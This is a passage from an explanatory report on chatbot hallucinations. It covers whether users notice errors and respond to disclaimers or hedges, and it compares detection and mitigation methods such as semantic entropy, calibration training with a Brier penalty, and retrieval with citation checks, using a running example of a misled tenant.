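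No one tells an investor that their portfolio was too cautious, and in 20 years they will have nothing to compare the result with. Mistakes in much legal advice also go unnoticed, because the advice never reaches a court. If the chatbot had told the tenant in Wellington only that the rent was going up, the tenant would have paid the extra $50 a week, and neither the landlord nor a judge would have had any reason to mention the form.

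## Do readers notice, and do warnings help?

The invented Act harms the tenant in Wellington only if they believe it is real and act on it, for example by paying the old rent in May and falling into arrears. A model's error rate therefore doesn't show how much harm its answers do. A model that gives 10 wrong answers in 100, nine of which readers act on, does more harm than one that gives 15, ten of which readers recognise as wrong.

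A review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey, described by the economic consulting firm Analysis Group (2026), separates three things that researchers often conflate: scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking, verification is checking it against other sources, and reliance is using it in a decision. A tenant could suspect that the Act is fake, never look it up and withhold the rent anyway. Much of the evidence on warnings covers only scepticism, because it comes from people rating answers they never have to use.

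### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' judgment of a model's answers with the model's own. Readers saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They had only this text, while the researchers could also measure the model's internal probability. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

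| Model and questions | Model's internal probability | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which of their answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the model too much.

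Longer explanations made this worse. In a second experiment, people were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in answers with short ones. They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

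*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people also found false health information more credible when a chatbot was more conversational. In the experiment, by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people tried what they thought was a new health assistant. It made false claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

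Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, similarly found that a warm chatbot led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. Training a model to be warm can also make it give more wrong answers. Politeness may have a different effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less likely to believe its false answers.

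### General disclaimers

Models now rarely include disclaimers in their medical answers, but a chatbot's interface may still always display one. In January 2026, ChatGPT's interface displayed a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should consider checking important information.

A preregistered experiment in Germany tested a notice of this kind in October 2023. The 508 participants read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and a randomly chosen group first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance. More than half of the participants failed a check on whether they had taken in what they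 were told about the data sources, but excluding these participants didn't change the result.

This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than it seems, because everything the chatbot said about sunscreen was correct. Readers were right to keep trusting it, so the experiment can't show whether the notice would have protected them from a false answer. Liao and Sundar tested a small warning icon on an assistant that did give false information, and the icon was not enough to reduce trust.

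One possible reason is that a general notice repeats what readers already assume. In February 2024 the German researchers showed 1,059 other people the same sunscreen text, attributed to either a chatbot or a scientist, without testing a disclaimer. People already trusted the chatbot a little less, rating its trustworthiness at 5.1 on a seven-point scale and the scientist's at 5.6, but the chatbot's rating was still well above the midpoint. In the first experiment, people's existing attitudes to chatbots were far more strongly associated with their trust than the disclaimer was.

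Some warnings do work. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), people rated the accuracy of genuine answers and of answers with minor or major fabrications. A warning helped them detect the fabrications without significantly lowering their ratings of genuine answers. But they had been asked to judge accuracy, so the warning was relevant to their task. Someone who has seen the same warning under every chat for a year has less reason to think about it.

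### Doubt about a particular answer

A hedge on one answer, unlike a permanent notice, gives readers a reason to treat that answer differently from others. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's replies began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. This is better evidence than a rating because people had to choose an answer, although they were not deciding about their own health.

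A small experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark had similar results. Witten (2025), in *How the chatbot earns your Trust*, reports that three master's students had 24 people ask a chatbot 20 yes/no questions. People found its confident replies more credible than its hedged ones, and more often chose the chatbot as their main source after a confident reply. But some reacted the opposite way, including one who said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." With only 24 people, the study is more useful for showing that reactions vary than for estimating the size of any effect.

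Recognising a doubtful answer doesn't always lead to a better decision. Steyvers and colleagues had models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In those cases readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When they doubted the model, they had only their own knowledge to rely on. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

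Labels added by the interface seem to influence readers less than hedges in the text. Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Half of the answers were seriously wrong. One gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day for a blood pressure drug that people normally start at 100 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage.

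On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked as low confidence scored 3.62. Correct answers also scored 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. The confidence label therefore affected perceived accuracy about as much as whether the answer was true, and neither had much effect. Participants were rating a screenshot, though, and someone about to take the drug might read the confidence label more carefully.

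Confidence scores are also ambiguous. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One user thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, which would make further checking seem pointless.

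More detailed warnings can backfire too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty for people making decisions with a model's help. Marks on individual words made people agree with the model more often overall. Marks on relations, roughly the connections a sentence asserts between things, made people click fewer links and search the web less. They apparently relied on the model's account of its own uncertainty instead of looking for independent evidence.

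### How often people check

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, nearly everyone said they verified a chatbot's responses at least sometimes. Thirty-nine people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. Searching online was among the most common methods, and asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common.

Chat records show what people do without relying on their memory. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real conversations. In 28.7% of the 368,644 cases where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for support or disputed the answer.

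That figure could overstate or understate how often users check answers. A user who searched the web in another tab and then kept chatting counts as having accepted the answer. The records also exclude people who read the last answer and left, as the tenant might before withholding the rent. And users can dispute an answer without looking anything up.

Hedges made only a small difference in these conversations. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who accepted the answer was about 10% higher. Differences between conversations were much larger. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Yazan and colleagues also found that some users always check and others never do. Users who always check don't need a warning, so a warning is of little use unless it reaches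 those who never check.

Language models often mention evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin detected phrases that invoke research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers they studied, and web addresses in 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the detected phrases they reviewed were genuine cases. The second may be too low if the saved records lost some links. Even so, answers were far more likely to mention evidence than to provide it. If a user then asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same system that made the claim, and it may invent a source or abandon a correct answer.

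Making answers easier to check can help people distrust false ones. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, an assistant gave false information, and some people got a button that let them see whether evidence supported its response. When checking was optional, nearly half of them used the button, and trust fell only among those who did. They may have been more suspicious to begin with. The experiment also didn't test whether such a button would help people keep their trust in a correct answer.

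### What caution costs

Any warning that makes people doubt wrong answers can make them doubt right ones too. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how a low-confidence sign affected correct and incorrect answers. They also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers. Readers can underuse good answers even without a warning, as participants in the Oxford patient study did.

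The better a warning picks out the errors, the fewer correct answers readers reject because of it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. If a general disclaimer leads readers to reject 150 answers at random, they avoid about 15 errors and lose 135 correct answers. If the model instead hedges on 150 answers, 60 of them wrong, readers who reject those avoid 60 errors and lose 90 correct answers. They still lose three correct answers for every two errors they avoid, which may be worthwhile when the advice is about drug doses but not when it is about house plants.

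If readers check the hedged answers instead of rejecting them, they can keep the correct ones, but checking takes time. At four minutes each, checking the 150 hedged answers takes 10 hours, while checking all 1,000 answers takes almost 67. Selective checking is therefore the only realistic option for most people, though here it would miss the 40 unhedged errors. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed admitted that they probably skip the sources when in a rush. In the survey, people on average neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too long.

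Misplaced confidence also hurts developers, but only if users discover the mistake. After people had rated the screenshots, Warren and colleagues told them whether the answer was correct. Among people who had seen a confidence sign, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Outside an experiment, nobody tells users the correct answer, so a tenant who never learns about the renewal form has no reason to trust the chatbot less.

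A hedge or highlight in the reply can't warn the tenant about that form, because the reply doesn't mention it. The tenant would have to reread the letter, where the 31 March deadline is at the end of the sentence announcing the increase.

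## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

Readers miss many errors even when they see a warning, so developers also try to catch or prevent errors before anyone reads the answer. Some methods compare several answers to the same question, some train the model to state its confidence accurately, and some give the model documents to answer from.

### Semantic entropy

A model that knows a fact should give the same answer every time, while a model that is guessing may give a different one. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a score called semantic entropy. Their program works in three steps:

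1. It asks the model the same question ten times, so that only the random draws differ.
2. It groups answers that mean the same. Another language model judges whether each answer entails the other, and two answers share a group only if the entailment holds in both directions. "60 days" and "Landlords must give sixty days' notice" therefore count as one answer.
3. It computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread over them.

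> semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

In the simplest version, p is a group's share of the ten answers. A fuller version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.

Suppose the tenant in Wellington asks how much notice a landlord must give of a rent increase. Of ten answers, five give 60 days, three give 90 and two give 30. The three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, so the entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the maximum, if all ten differed. A product could decline to answer, or run a search, whenever the entropy passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would hold back the correct answer, 60 days, because entropy measures how much the answers disagree and can't identify which one is right.

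Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.69. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now very old.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one. Grouping them adds 18 entailment judgments if all ten agree and as many as 90 if no two do. The model can write the ten answers at the same time, so the delay grows less than the computing does, but the user still has to wait for the check to finish.

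Longer texts take more computation to check. Two sampled biographies of the same person may differ only because one covers the person's family and the other covers their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. With two questions per claim, a reply containing ten claims would need 60 extra answers.

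### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten answers send the tenant to a county court, the entropy is zero and the advice looks safe even if it is wrong. Post-training may worsen this problem, because assistants can give very similar answers even when they are uncertain, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026).

The method did badly on GPT-5.4, a recent model. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested it on seven sets of questions and found an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.62. Depending on the set, for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced false answers, all the sampled answers fell into a single group, which gives a score of zero.

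Those percentages probably overstate how often models repeat the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, not by entailment. One false answer in their data differs from the right one only in the year, 2021 instead of 2022, and two such answers could easily end up in the same group. On financial summaries and handwritten cheques, standard semantic entropy was no better than chance because the grouping had hidden differences between the samples. A measure that kept the degrees of similarity between the same samples scored 0.75 and 0.77. On finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, however, this finer measure reached only 0.54, so repeated errors are probably a problem there.

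In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested directly for persistent errors. They asked two small models trivia questions, then varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings. In 62% of the cases where a model answered wrongly, at least one variation produced the right answer, while 36% stayed wrong throughout. Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", which is roughly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

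Correction methods based on uncertainty fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged, but only 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the persistent errors. Adding an invitation to answer "I don't know" to some of the prompts cut the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4%. But an error stopped counting as persistent if even one answer among dozens expressed doubt, so a user who asks once could still get a confident wrong answer.

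An invention that starts as a guess can become hard to detect once the model builds on it. After naming a fake Act, for example, a model can easily go on to describe its section 12. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested four small Qwen models and found 28–34% lower semantic entropy on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run. The follow-on claims were also nearly four times as numerous. This is a single-author study of models far smaller than commercial ones, but it suggests that semantic entropy works best for detecting the start of an error and worst for detecting the explanation built on it.

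### Cheaper and stronger detectors

A developer can avoid most of the extra computation that sampling requires by estimating semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained simple classifiers to do this from a single answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers across 17 datasets. On question answering, the probes beat semantic entropy for three of four small models and roughly equalled it for the fourth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.81 and semantic entropy scored 0.63. However, semantic entropy was calculated from only five samples, half as many as in the original test. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which most businesses that rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

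Those businesses can combine several weaker signals. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both semantic entropy and token probabilities. It scored best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs answers that people have already marked right or wrong. *BEACON* (2026) used semantic entropy as one of 31 signals and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.82 in its best run. No method that Pawar and colleagues tried on GPT-5.4 scored above 0.81 on any set of questions, and on some sets the best score was about 0.7.

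Another option is to compare answers from different models. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues took two answers from each of five small models instead of ten from one. When a model kept giving the same answer, the other models disagreed with it more often if that answer was wrong. This method catches some confident errors without extra samples, and it works best when a question has one right answer. It can't catch errors that the models share. For example, five models trained mostly on American text could all recommend the county court.

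These detectors are much weaker on interpretive text. On news summaries, semantic entropy scored only 0.52 to 0.56 in Li and colleagues' comparison, and none of the 16 detectors reached 0.70 on any of the four main models. Two faithful summaries can differ because they select different points, so disagreement isn't a sign of error. GPT-4o mini produced the labels, and its mistakes may have lowered the scores somewhat.

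### Rewarding honest confidence

A detector checks a finished answer, but a developer can also train the model to give a useful confidence figure with it. Ordinary training for reasoning models uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as most benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

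> reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model states 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, which averages 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.49. If it states 0.4, the average is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If the true chance is p and the model states q, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model's choice of q affects only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p.

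A model trained on the penalty alone could avoid it by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The point for a right answer removes this incentive. A model whose stated confidence p matches its chance of being right earns p² on average, so the 40% answer earns 0.16 and the deliberately wrong one earns 0. The point would not be enough with a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. The 40% answer would then earn about −0.27 on average, so the deliberately wrong one would score higher.

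The Brier penalty also doesn't require anyone to choose a single weight for errors, whereas stating a scoring rule in the question requires that choice each time. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives almost the same reward by averaging over every confidence threshold a user might set.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For many of the questions, they left out some of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares the result with that of ordinary training. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions, on subjects such as mathematics and trivia.

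| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The penalty almost eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. On other questions it halved the error, but the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, which makes it a poor guide. Confidence also still separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69 on the training task. Much of the improvement came from matching confidence to the model's overall accuracy, which helps less with deciding which answer to check.

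The trained model's replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training, because it analysed its uncertainty before stating a figure. Leaving out the analysis cut the length to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error to 0.09, which seems a good trade-off for many products. A version for mathematics that was first trained on examples of such analysis was better calibrated on unfamiliar subjects but less accurate on them, at 43.8% compared with 50.9% without the examples.

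The later *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that users can get some of the benefit without retraining by presenting the model's answer as their own text before asking for a confidence level.

### Confidence scores in long prose

A single confidence percentage is of little use when an explanation of a lease makes a dozen claims. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two small models to add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. During training, another model checked each sentence against evidence, and the reward was higher when the score matched the result. On three sets of questions requiring long answers, these scores were better calibrated than those from methods that sample repeatedly, and were produced 20 times faster.

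Training for honest confidence can work in long prose, at least for factual sentences. Zhang and colleagues chose factuality because a checker can assess it objectively, but this leaves out much of what goes wrong in an interpretation. "Your rent will go up to $600 on 1 May" could score 10 even though it omits the renewal form. The chatbot's sentence about the landlord's motive, the fake Act and the county court makes several claims but would get only one score. A low score would be justified, but the tenant wouldn't know which claims to distrust.

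### Answering from documents

Retrieval is meant to reduce invented facts by giving the model relevant text to work from. A search program finds passages related to the question, usually by comparing words or embeddings, and adds them to the prompt. The model writes its answer from them, often with a link after each sentence. An organisation can update the documents without retraining the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that a system restricted to approved sources can more safely refuse to answer when those sources contain no evidence.

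This can fail in several places. Sometimes the collection has no source for the answer, and the model should report that. Better searching would not have helped the legal tool that was asked about a judge who never existed, because it should have found nothing and instead returned another judge's decision.

At other times the search finds a bad source and the model reports it accurately, as the chatbots NewsGuard tested presumably did once they could search the web. Such an answer would pass a citation check, because the cited page supports it. The remedy is to choose better sources, which is easier for a law publisher than for a chatbot that searches the whole web.

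The model can also misread a good source, as when a legal tool presented a Missouri law as valid and cited the judgment that struck it down. Someone has to compare each claim with its cited source to catch such errors, though an entailment model can do some of the checking.

### How often a citation supports its sentence

Two rates describe how well an answer cites its sources. Suppose a reply has ten factual sentences, eight of which have links, and six of those links lead to a page that supports the sentence. Then 75% of the citations support their sentences, but only 60% of the sentences have support. A model could reach 100% on the first rate by citing one page correctly and leaving the other nine sentences without links. Neither rate measures whether the cited pages are accurate.

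The best-known recent measurements, such as the European broadcasters' 31% for attribution problems and the 17–33% for the legal research tools, are percentages of whole answers rather than individual citations. The legal figure also includes false statements. A link picked at random may therefore support its sentence even if the answer contains a bad citation elsewhere.

Detectors can check answers written from retrieved text for unsupported statements. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best detector for each model used that model's internal activity and scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on this task. Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.61.

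Retrieval takes extra time to search and makes the prompt much longer, and checking citations means comparing every linked sentence with its source. Strict reliance on sources can also leave questions unanswered, as it often did with Ask Practical Law AI. Abstaining when sampled answers conflict also holds back some right answers, as it did in the SimpleQA check.

### Failures that these methods leave alone

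Most work on reducing these failures targets invented facts, largely because they are the easiest failure to score. In the reply to the tenant, sampling would probably flag the fake Act, and a search of New Zealand statutes would not find it, but neither method would add the renewal form that the reply left out.

A faithfulness check can catch some unsupported inferences, such as a motive for the increase that the letter doesn't give. Cultural assumptions are harder to detect by comparing answers, because ten samples, or five models, may share them. Naming the user's country is still the partial remedy that takes the least effort. Listing the source's facts and looking for each one in the summary can catch some omissions, but it requires another full reading of the source and still missed most of the incomplete clinical notes.

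The table also includes the main evidence from earlier tests. A dash means that none of these studies tested the method on that failure.

| Failure | Comparing several answers | Rewarding honest confidence | Retrieval and source checks | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Works on short answers, but misses repeated errors | Lowers stated confidence in doubtful answers | Fewer errors, but many remain | Penalties for wrong answers, stated in the question |
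| Unsupported inference | Near chance on news summaries | – | Can catch claims that the source doesn't support | Instructions not to turn correlations into causes |
| Overconfidence | Gives a rough measure of doubt | Good evidence on short answers, some on long ones | – | Presenting the answer as the user's |
| Cultural assumptions and weaker languages | – | – | A correct local custom helps and a false one harms | Naming the country |
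| Oversimplification and omission | – | – | Checking claims doesn't reveal omissions | Listing the source's facts finds some omissions |
| **Main cost** | Usually five or more answers per question | Retraining, and up to 2.7 times as many tokens | Search time, longer prompts, unanswered questions | Extra prompting or another reading of the source |
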